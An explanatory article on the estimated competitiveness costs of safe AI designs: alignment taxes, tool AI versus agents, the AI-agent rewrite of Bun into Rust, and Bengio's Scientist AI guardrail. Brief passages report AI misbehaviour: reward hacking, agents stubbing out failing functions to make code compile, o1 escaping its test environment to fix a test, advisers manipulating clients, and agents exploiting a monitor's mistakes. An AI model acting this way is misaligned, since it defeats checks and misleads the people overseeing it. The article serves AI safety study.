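# What safe AI designs are estimated to cost in competitiveness

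## What a competitiveness cost is and how one is estimated

The competitiveness cost of a safe AI design is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by using it instead of the strongest available alternative. AI safety researchers have proposed designs that limit a system to giving advice, change how developers train it, or make its release depend on a proof or an inspection. Critics of these designs, and often the people who propose them, expect that a developer who ignored the restriction could build something stronger, or build it sooner or for less money. The size of that gap matters because a company that expects to lose its customers, or a government that expects to fall behind a rival, has a reason not to use the safe design.

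Much of the literature calls this cost the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of aligning a system, relative to building an unaligned one. The word "tax" is a little misleading, since the cost may be developers' time, extra computing or weaker performance. The tax can range from zero, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a complete loss of performance, which leaves a choice between unaligned AI and none. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it, and both require some idea of how large it is.

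Companies build the strongest current AI systems by first pretraining a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. They then shape its behaviour, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. RL on long tasks helps turn the model into an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, with little human direction at each step. RL also leads to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Most safe designs leave out some part of this approach, such as rewards for distant results or the freedom to act. The competitiveness cost of leaving it out is defined only relative to a baseline, the less restricted system the safe one is compared with.

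### Performance, money and time

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways an AI system can compete with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can create it as soon as the others, or not much later. When Kokotajlo searched a forum for alignment researchers, he found that people who called a design "competitive" usually meant its performance, sometimes its cost, and sometimes both without separating them.

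He separates them because different contests reward different strengths. In a scenario he calls FOOM, one laboratory's system crosses a threshold, improves very rapidly and gives its owners a decisive advantage. The outcome depends almost entirely on whose system is ready first, so a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 more days. In a second scenario, billions of AI agents fill the world economy over several decades, so price and performance decide who wins and a late start hardly matters. In a third, powerful factions compete for almost ten years, mostly through strategy and propaganda, and the quality of a faction's AI advisers matters far more than their price.

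The same design can therefore look competitive in one scenario and uncompetitive in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularisation, which modifies an AI to avoid having large effects on the world. He thought it was cost-competitive, fairly date-competitive, and good enough in performance for the gradual economic scenario. He thought it was a poor choice for the struggle between factions, because an adviser to a world leader is useless without impact. By contrast, he thought a scheme for scaling up systems that imitate humans would be expensive and not especially strong, but that its weakness wouldn't matter in the FOOM scenario as long as the system cleared the threshold. Kokotajlo called these ratings "mere hot takes", but his argument that a design's competitiveness cost depends on the scenario holds even if they are wrong.

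Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made similar distinctions from a company's point of view. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes (the model gets worse at something), development taxes (staff time, computing, payments to people who rate the model's answers) and time-to-deployment taxes (the months between a pretrained model and a releasable one). Leike also gives figures, which few writers on the subject do. His example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He puts its development cost at 5–20% of GPT-3's, which he calls a pretty rough guess. Collecting data, training and evaluation took about nine months for GPT-3, and later, with code and data to reuse, about three. Leike warns against assuming that this saving will continue, because more capable models will at some point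 need alignment techniques that the old pipeline does not contain.

Leike proposes to express performance taxes in terms of computing as well. Inference is the computing a finished model does each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more inference to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that must always answer twice, so that the user can get the better answer, has a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that must answer four times on a tenth of its tasks, but that counts all four answers. Only the three extra answers should count, as in the 100% example, so the tax is 30%. This small slip shows how easily two people can report different taxes for the same system.

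The tax a developer can bear also varies widely. Leike thinks 10% might be prohibitive for a company that sells access to a language model, since customers can easily switch suppliers. He could accept a tax of 10 or even 100 times for AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not compete for customers. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford.

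The safety tax also changes as AI improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats it as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability at each level of AI capability. Some problems, like noisy signals, have a solution that engineers find once and can then apply with little further investment, such as error-correcting codes. Others, such as computer security, need new investment as the technology advances. Many are a mixture, so the tax peaks and then settles at a lower, permanent level. Cotton-Barratt expects society to manage easily if the peak never exceeds 0.1%, and to need very serious coordination if safety investment reaches 1,000 times capability investment. Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* defines success as the share of resources spent on alignment shrinking towards zero as systems become more powerful. An experiment on a current model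 measures one point on such a curve, usually an early one.

### The choice of baseline

InstructGPT also shows how the choice of baseline can change the tax from negative to positive. Leike compares it with the unaligned pretrained model, and by that measure the tax was negative for most uses, since a pretrained model isn't trained to help the user. Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. But Leike notes that this result leaves out content restrictions. Compared with a model trained to be just as helpful but without refusals, the tax from safety measures could only be positive. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had stricter limits at launch than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which attracted more users. Leike mentions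 this as a possible performance tax, but adds that the products also differed in other ways.

In estimating the cost of the designs that safety researchers now propose, the important choice is whether to compare them with an AI that exists or one that does not. A researcher can train two models on the same mathematics problems, one with rewards for correct final answers and the other under some safer scheme, and compare their scores. This gives a clear measurement, but only for today's models. Christiano's baseline is much more demanding, an AI as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. Most of the worries behind these designs concern future agents that run projects for months, which nobody can test yet.

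The two baselines can disagree in either direction. If future agents get their power mainly from long-horizon RL, a design that forgoes it will seem to give up almost nothing on today's short tasks but much more later. Reward hacking can have the opposite effect. An unrestricted agent that constantly games its rewards may need so much supervision that it loses much of its advantage, in which case comparing the safe design with an idealised agent exaggerates what the design gives up.

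### Four ways to reach a figure

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers build two systems that differ only in the safety restriction and compare the results. This method can show better than any other that the restriction caused a difference. However, the result is established only for the tasks and scale tested, and scale can matter a great deal.

Small experiments may understate the competitiveness cost of a safe design, as research on efficiency illustrates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less computing a developer needs each year for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the implied gain of 22,000 times with small experiments that removed the key innovations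 one at a time. They could account for less than a factor of ten, and for less than 100 after adding innovations from the wider literature. Much of the rest appears to depend on the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho describes one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type called the LSTM in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If the LSTM were a safe design, the small experiment would have understated its cost by a factor of about four. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs, those behind the most capable systems of their time, have reached more than ten billion times the size of the larger run.

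Accounting estimates the cost by adding up the extra computing, staff hours or fees that a design requires. It suits measures such as an inspection before release, where the work is a list of tasks. Its main weakness is that the inputs can be uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a model's training compute (the number of calculations that go into training it) into dollars. They divide the calculations by the chips' actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume that chips reach between 15% and 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For one video model that the Chinese company MiniMax had already released, the estimate runs from $5 million to $51 million. An estimate for a design that nobody has built is unlikely to be more precise. Accounting also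 gives little information about performance, since it can price an extra training run without showing whether the run produces a system that customers want.

Unlike the other two methods, theoretical argument can be applied to systems that do not exist yet. It involves working out what a restriction removes and whether anything else could replace it. Kokotajlo argues, for example, that in a highly competitive economy at least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that an aligned AI will not. The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but does not establish its size, and Kokotajlo grants that the gains from cutting corners may be small. Christiano writes more generally that if a design forbids some technique, it is easy to see that the design is not competitive in every situation, but "very hard to know exactly how uncompetitive it is". He concludes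 that researchers should aim for designs with almost no cost, because it is easy to be too optimistic when guessing that a moderate cost will be tolerable.

The remaining method is expert judgement, in which someone who knows the field gives a number or a ranking, as Evan Hubinger did in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Leike's 5–20% is also a judgement, though from someone close to the project. Experts can judge any design at any date, but outsiders have trouble checking their judgements, and two experts who disagree may only have different baselines in mind. Many figures combine methods, starting from a measured overhead and applying an assumed trend.

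### From extra compute to months of delay

A need for extra compute can be converted into a delay. Suppose a safe design needs k times the baseline's compute to reach the same capability, and the developers of both designs have the same compute budget. The safe system is then only as capable as a baseline system from when developers had 1/k as much compute. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years, t, satisfies g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g.

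*Trends in AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that g has been about 5 since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At g = 5, a design that needs twice the compute is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years behind, or about five months, and one that needs 100 times the compute is about 2.9 years behind.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues found that this requirement halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3 times a year. If safe and unsafe designs benefit equally, the two factors multiply and g becomes 15. A design that needs twice the compute is then about three months behind, and one that needs a hundred times the compute is about 1.7 years behind.

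The compute figure is current, but the factor of 3 may be too low because it covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Ho's best guess in 2026, for all of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he says it could change from one day to the next. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. It tracks the cheapest model to reach a level that others have already reached, so its rate fits a developer that is catching up better than one in the lead. The table shows how much the answer changes with the rate used.

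| Yearly growth | Design needs 2x compute | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x | 5.2 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 3x | 3.1 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 10x | 2.1 months | 7 months | 1.2 years |
| Compute 2.5x | 9.1 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

When progress is faster, the same gap in compute means a shorter delay, so a two-month delay in a fast year can matter as much as a five-month delay in a slow one. In the first two rows, a doubling of compute corresponds to a delay of roughly 90 to 160 days. That is about the size of the lead that decides the outcome in Kokotajlo's FOOM scenario, but it would matter very little in an economy that changes over decades.

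Most importantly, the conversion assumes that the safe developer can keep buying compute at the frontier's pace. A company whose product sells less well has less money for chips, so its delay grows each year. The whole frontier may also slow down, and the last row of the table uses Epoch AI's figure for the growth in AI chip sales, 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies have grown faster than this because they still use a limited part of the world's supply, and that within a few years they may have to grow at the pace of chip production. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year and could reach an economic limit of nine months by around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. If compute stopped growing and only efficiency improved, at 3 times a year,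 the twofold design would be almost eight months behind and the hundredfold one more than four years.

The cost in money depends on whether a safe design applies only to the final training run or also to the experiments before it. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If a safe design doubles the cost of the final run alone, OpenAI's research compute bill rises by about a tenth. If it makes the final run a hundred times as expensive, the bill grows about tenfold. If every preliminary experiment has to use the safe design too, the whole bill doubles in the first case and grows a hundredfold in the second.

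A lagging developer can copy what works from the leaders, which should shorten the delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying probably does not make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because a follower needs months for a new training run while the leaders move on. The compute trend may also be a poor way to estimate the delay, since Ho observes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute.

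The formula also works only if more compute can make up for whatever the restriction took away. That is plausible for a training method that is merely less efficient. But a system whose rules forbid it to act on its own may answer questions better with 100 times the compute and still leave every action to a person, a difference that can't be measured in months.

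## Tool AI that advises but does not act

A tool AI answers questions, makes predictions or recommends plans, while people decide what to do and do it themselves. The restriction applies to how people use a system, so a developer can impose it on almost any model. For example, the same chatbot is a tool when it drafts an email for someone to send, and an agent when it has permission to send the email, read the reply and answer it. The safety argument is that a system that can't act can do harm only through a person, who has a chance to notice that something is wrong. Relying on a person also makes tool AI less competitive, because every action has to wait for them.

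### Karnofsky's proposal and the replies

The best-known version of the tool AI idea comes from Holden Karnofsky (2012). His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-led, would not recommend the institute, now called MIRI. The institute wanted to work out a goal that a vastly superhuman AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought switching on such an AI would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked its design.

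Karnofsky's model for a safer kind of AI was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to take another. He said tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the result for a person, including A's probable effects and other high-scoring actions, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can almost always separate the calculation from the execution, so Karnofsky argued that a developer could keep all of the system's intelligence without letting it act. He thought such a tool might be good enough at reasoning about AI safety to make the institute's research unnecessary.

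Karnofsky did not estimate how much competitiveness the restriction would sacrifice, but his answers to objections show where he expected some loss. One objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that developers could stop reviewing kinds of request that had proved safe. So he accepted that constant approval would be a burden, but each exemption from review makes the tool more like an agent. Another objection was that developers racing for power would choose agents in order to win. He did not dispute this, but replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the sensible response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

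Replies in 2012 focused on the summary step, which Karnofsky had made sound easy. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its reason for the move is a search through billions of positions. An AI that proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer treatment may rely on a prediction about protein folding that no doctor can check. If the developer trains the system to give explanations that people find convincing, it may learn to convince them of falsehoods. Human checks are therefore weakest on the problems where a superhuman adviser would be most valuable.

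The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that following a tool AI's good advice may often mean turning it into an agent. When a user asks for the most efficient plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI, which may be far better than anything else the user has. The best plan may therefore often be to let the AI carry out the work.

### People as the slow step

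The best-known case against tool AI is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that agents will outcompete tools in the market because tools rely on people to act, and people are slow and make mistakes. The second is that a system allowed to act will also become better at answering questions.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If human work takes up a share h of a process's time and people keep doing it, then speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is an automated trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay. Better software can at most double the system's speed.

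A tool's competitive disadvantage against an agent grows as AI improves. Suppose a job has nine hours of machine work and one hour of human review. At first the tool takes ten hours and the agent, which skips the review, takes nine, a difference of 11%. If the machine becomes 10 times as fast but the review still takes an hour, the tool takes 1.9 hours and the agent 0.9, so the tool is about half as fast. At 100 times the speed, the tool takes 12 times as long as the agent.

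People who act on an AI's advice may also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", which pairs a human with a program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested, but still contributed a good deal. He writes that from about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. He expects people who oversee capable systems to lose skill, as drivers do when they always follow satellite navigation, until they introduce more errors than they correct.

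The strongest answer to the economic claim is that speed matters less in some decisions than in others. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that missile guidance and financial trading will favour direct control by AI. He thinks high-level strategy is different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what they want. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a set of excellent options. A leader in a hurry could choose one quickly, and a leader with more time could agree in advance on a strategy that provides for a fast response. American nuclear strategy, for example, takes years to plan but allows for a very swift counterstrike.

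Drexler makes a similar argument about research. He distinguishes participation, where a person is involved in each round of the work, from guidance and monitoring, where people set objectives, assess results and step in when something looks wrong. He argues that only participation has to slow the work down. This is plausible, but a system that works through many steps between human decisions is already an agent. Drexler doesn't object to agents with limited tasks. He proposes a large collection of specialised AI services, including some such agents, instead of one general agent that improves itself. He gives good reasons to think the world could do without the general agent, but they don't show that a system limited to advice would stay competitive.

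Advice can also be unsafe, because an adviser trained to produce good results has a reason to manipulate clients into following its advice. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose plan X would be worth 100 and clients accept it 30% of the time, while plan Y would be worth 60 and clients accept it 90% of the time. An adviser scored on actual results earns an average of 30 for X and 54 for Y, so it recommends the worse plan, and it would score higher by pressing clients to accept either. An adviser scored on the value of the plan if followed recommends X and gains nothing from pressure. In theory this change makes the adviser no less competitive. But Drexler warns that developers compete for customers, and the most appealing advice may sell best, whether or not it is good.

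Human review makes a tool less competitive than an agent only if competitors can skip the review. In medicine, the law requires people to oversee trials whoever or whatever chose the drug, so an agent would have to wait for the same trial as a tool. In high-frequency trading, firms can remove people from the process, so a tool that has to wait for a person is useless.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

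If Gwern's second claim is right, tool AI would be at a disadvantage even where speed doesn't matter. He argues that the skills a system uses to choose actions also help it learn, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, which experiments to run and even how to design its successor. A tool trained on a fixed data set gives its best guess, and more data of the same kind may not help much.

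Gwern cites a theoretical result that a learner allowed an error of ε needs on the order of 1/ε examples if they are random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it can choose them. For example, a learner might have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where one category ends and another begins. With random examples, it needs about 1,000 to locate the point to within 0.001. If it can choose them, it needs about 10, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time and halve the range with every answer. Gwern calls this a toy problem, and real problems are rarely this neat. His most impressive practical example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned by predicting the moves of human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never appeared in the human games.

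Gwern also offers a proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose only to answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever an action would help. But this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act, and that learning this doesn't weaken its other abilities. He acknowledges that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing to train, and that some need more data. The proof also doesn't estimate how large the agent's advantage is.

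Much of the advantage he describes doesn't require a system to act in the world. One of his examples is attention, the mechanism that lets a neural network focus on some parts of its input. Language models depend on it, and it works just as well in a model that only answers questions. Choosing training data and tuning a network's design happen before release, when a developer can supervise them. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and the finished program could just as well have displayed its best move for a person to consider.

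The claim that tools are less intelligent than agents applies mainly to tools that developers train without letting them act. A company could train a model with reinforcement learning (RL) on long tasks and then sell it only as an adviser, and the model would keep most of what it had learned. Even a tool that never learned by acting could keep most of the intelligence, losing only what comes from practice, if most of that intelligence comes from pretraining. Language models acquire a great deal of their ability in pretraining, before any RL, and Gwern himself calls RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

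However, even a well-trained model that only advises gets less feedback during use than one that can act. A coding model that can run a program receives the error message and tries again, while one that can only suggest code has to wait for a person to report what happened.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives figures for a project carried out by AI agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in the programming language Zig. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner had AI agents translate all of Bun into Rust in 11 days, with himself as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers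 about a year, and says his team would never have done that.

Sumner has a stake in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But the result is real. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sign that the new Bun was already running on customers' machines.

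Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections, with about 64 copies running at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and fixing one structural problem exposed some 16,000 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to compile and pass its tests. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

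The agents made mistakes that a person had to notice. Soon after the full run began, copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work. They also replaced functions with errors with empty placeholders when told to get everything to compile. Sumner stopped both problems by changing the instructions, and otherwise spent much of the 11 days reading the agents' output.

Under a strict tool rule, Claude could still have written all the code, but a person would have had to approve it and put it in place. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At an assumed reading speed of 300 lines an hour, reviewing them would take one engineer about 3,364 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

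The rate of 300 lines an hour is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table compares the review time with a year's work by three engineers, taken as 6,000 hours.

| Assumed reading speed | Hours for the original 535,496 lines | Hours for the 1,009,272 added lines | Labour saved, reading all added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 3,570 | 6,728 | none |
| 300 lines an hour | 1,785 | 3,364 | 44% |
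| 600 lines an hour | 892 | 1,682 | 72% |

A tool would therefore still have saved a lot of labour at the middle speed, but far less than the agents did. Sumner could not have done the review alone in the 11 days, which contain only 264 hours. Ten reviewers working separately, each for 40 hours a week, would have needed more than eight weeks. At $100 an hour, also an assumption, their time would have cost about $336,000, twice the computing bill.

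Weaker checking takes less time, but it removes much of the reason for having a tool AI. Reading a random tenth of the new lines would take 336 hours. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, places where the new version broke something that used to work, and a one-tenth sample would have missed 17 of them on average. Approving each of the 6,502 batches of changes without reading it closely would take 108 hours at one minute each. But in the busiest hour the agents submitted 695 batches, which would leave an approver about five seconds for each.

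A careful line-by-line comparison of the two versions might not have caught the regressions either. According to Sumner, most of them came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line of code sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of the released program.

Sumner relied on automatic tests, reviews by other copies of Claude, and reading a lot of the code himself. The tests made more than 1.3 million checks on one platform, and they worked for the new version because they did not depend on the language Bun was written in. This made the project unusually suitable for agents. Most software has no such test suite and no older version to compare with, so removing people from the work would be riskier, and the advantage of agents over tools would probably be smaller.

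The example also shows that nearly all of the extra hours a tool AI requires come from making sure that someone understands the work before approving it, and that understanding is the source of the safety benefit. Sumner's agents often ran the compiler once, saved the errors to a file and then worked through them. A person could have started those runs by hand, along with the 135 test builds that preceded the final version, though passing along the results of every local test would have been tedious. Having a person carry out these steps would have added relatively little time if that person trusted whatever the AI produced.

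The productivity gain may also be smaller than one would guess from a million lines of code. The new Bun fixes 128 bugs, and in Sumner's tests it was about 2–5% faster. He writes that when Claude Code switched to it, startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". If a tool had produced the same improvement a few months later, most users would have lost very little.

### Where the benefits would survive

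The claim that tool AI keeps most of the benefits of agents is most convincing for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. If a job takes a person d hours and checking the AI's version takes c hours, the tool saves a fraction 1 − c/d of the labour. In the Bun example, c/d was 0.56 at the middle reading speed, so the tool would save 44%. For a puzzle whose solution is obvious once found, the fraction is close to 1, and an agent could save little more. The claim is also more convincing for choices that people make rarely and carefully, like Drexler's strategic decisions, because a few days of human thought add little to the total time.

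Routine, high-volume work is the opposite case, and companies expect to sell a great deal of AI for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Gwern thinks regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them would never go away. Even Drexler expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, though he thinks it would offer little that the AI services he proposes couldn't. A company is therefore unlikely to restrict itself to tools across its whole business while its rivals sell agents. Proposals to ban or cap autonomous general systems are meant to address this problem.

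A rule that limits a product to advice may also be hard to maintain, because connecting a language model to a command line is a small change that turns an adviser into an agent. The model may already have learned to behave like one. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, though it had only learned to predict text. Restricting what a system may do doesn't remove what it learned in training, which is why Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal also changes the training, to produce a predictor without goals.

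## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without goals

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit AI safety lab LawZero, thinks both stages of ordinary training give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who try to stay alive and protect their own kind, and reinforcement learning teaches it to pursue whatever earns a reward. His alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

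*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could consult it, companies could use it as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, and developers could use it when building more capable AI. Bengio has since begun working on an agent built from the predictor. The loss in competitiveness depends heavily on the use. A guardrail adds expense but leaves the existing agent unchanged, while a Scientist AI that replaces the agent has to do the agent's work.

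### Separating what people claim from what is true

An ordinary language model learns what a person would probably write next, which may be false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this that starts with the training data. A program turns the raw text into statements that are either true or false, and tags each one. Most become records that someone claimed something, with the source and date. The researchers reserve the factual tag, "X is true", for direct measurements, proven theorems, the output of programs that have been run, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. "The Earth is flat" therefore enters the data only as something a flat-Earth society said.

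The predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would give y after updating its initial beliefs on all the data. Those initial beliefs favour theories with short descriptions. For example, suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a blog would praise it 90% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After the blog praises the drug, the posterior probability that it works is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, whereas a model that had learned to imitate blogs would recommend the drug.

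A component called the explainer looks for such explanations. Given a question, it proposes latent statements, which would help explain the data but whose truth can't be read from the data. For the blog, these might include "the drug works" and "the blogger owns shares in the manufacturer". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses the estimates in its answer. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the explainer must propose "X is true" as a candidate. This gives the predictor practice with the factual tag on subjects such as psychology and politics, where there are few verified facts.

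In an April 2026 interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that the verified facts mainly teach the system a way of talking about reality that people can later use to question it. Wiblin asked whether a habit learned from mathematics and programs would carry over to human affairs. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. An uncertain answer is safer than a confident mistake, but a customer might prefer a competitor's product that gives a definite answer and is usually right.

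### The guardrail and the rule about consequences

Ordinary code, which the researchers call a scaffold, controls whether an answer is released. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). People choose the threshold and can describe the harm in ordinary language, which Bengio considers more realistic than requiring a mathematical definition.

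The threshold α determines how much the guardrail reduces the system's usefulness. At α = 1, the scaffold withholds an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% but releases one that would raise it from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds rise by 1.1 in the first case and only 0.81 in the second. Lowering α enough to block the second answer would also block more harmless answers whose estimated risk is slightly above a tiny baseline.

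The rule that most separates Scientist AI from current practice is consequence-invariance. Developers may train the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, and may not reward it, penalise it or choose between versions of it because of what its answers cause. This excludes RL on outcomes in the world. It also excludes releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out better. A forecast can come true because people believed it, so this kind of selection would favour a system that influences events. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and observations made after its release can go into the data for a later training run.

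In return, Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They count a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

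They expect R to be tiny because a harm that is hard to cause would require many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They don't claim that real errors are independent, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or an agent built on top of the predictor. So even a developer who accepts the theorem would not know how much safety the design provides.

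### Bengio's cost claims

Bengio doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost significantly more than training an ordinary model. Both would use the same raw data, type of network and method of adjusting parameters, and would differ only in the training objective and how the data is presented. He adds that the predictor would benefit from any improvements other developers make to their networks.

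Rewriting the data would probably cost little. If the training text contains 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a language model can read and rewrite it for $1 per million tokens, the total would be $15 million. Engineers would decide which databases count as verified, so people wouldn't have to check each statement. The explainer could add much more to the cost of training than the rewriting does.

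Wiblin gave a separate estimate for using a Scientist AI as a monitor. He suggested that a company would have to train two models if it wanted the monitor to be as capable as the agent it watches, which would double the compute. Bengio called this "roughly right". If the company has to split a fixed budget between the two models, this is the twofold case worked out earlier, a delay of three to five months. If the extra compute goes only into the final training run, the company's costs rise to much less than double.

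Bengio said that using a full-sized language model as a monitor also doubles the cost, so he thinks an honest monitor would be no more expensive than an untrustworthy one. This is true only if the company would otherwise train a separate model as the monitor. Wiblin mentioned that Anthropic seemed to be using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos. A company that does this pays to run the model twice but to train it only once, so a Scientist AI of the same size would still require an extra training run.

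Bengio also said that a guardrail needs less compute than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Running both would then take less than double the agent's compute, but he also worried that a smarter agent could find and exploit a small monitor's mistakes. A small Scientist AI's ability to avoid this problem depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty. Bengio wants it to reject any action it can't judge reliably, but each unnecessary rejection makes the agent less useful.

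He expects a Scientist AI to perform at least as well as an ordinary model trained with the same data and compute. An ordinary model can write a plausible chain of reasoning that doesn't support its answer, whereas the explainer's statements must have probabilities that are consistent with one another. He also argues that a model that has learned causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations, because the causes stay the same when the surface features of the data change.

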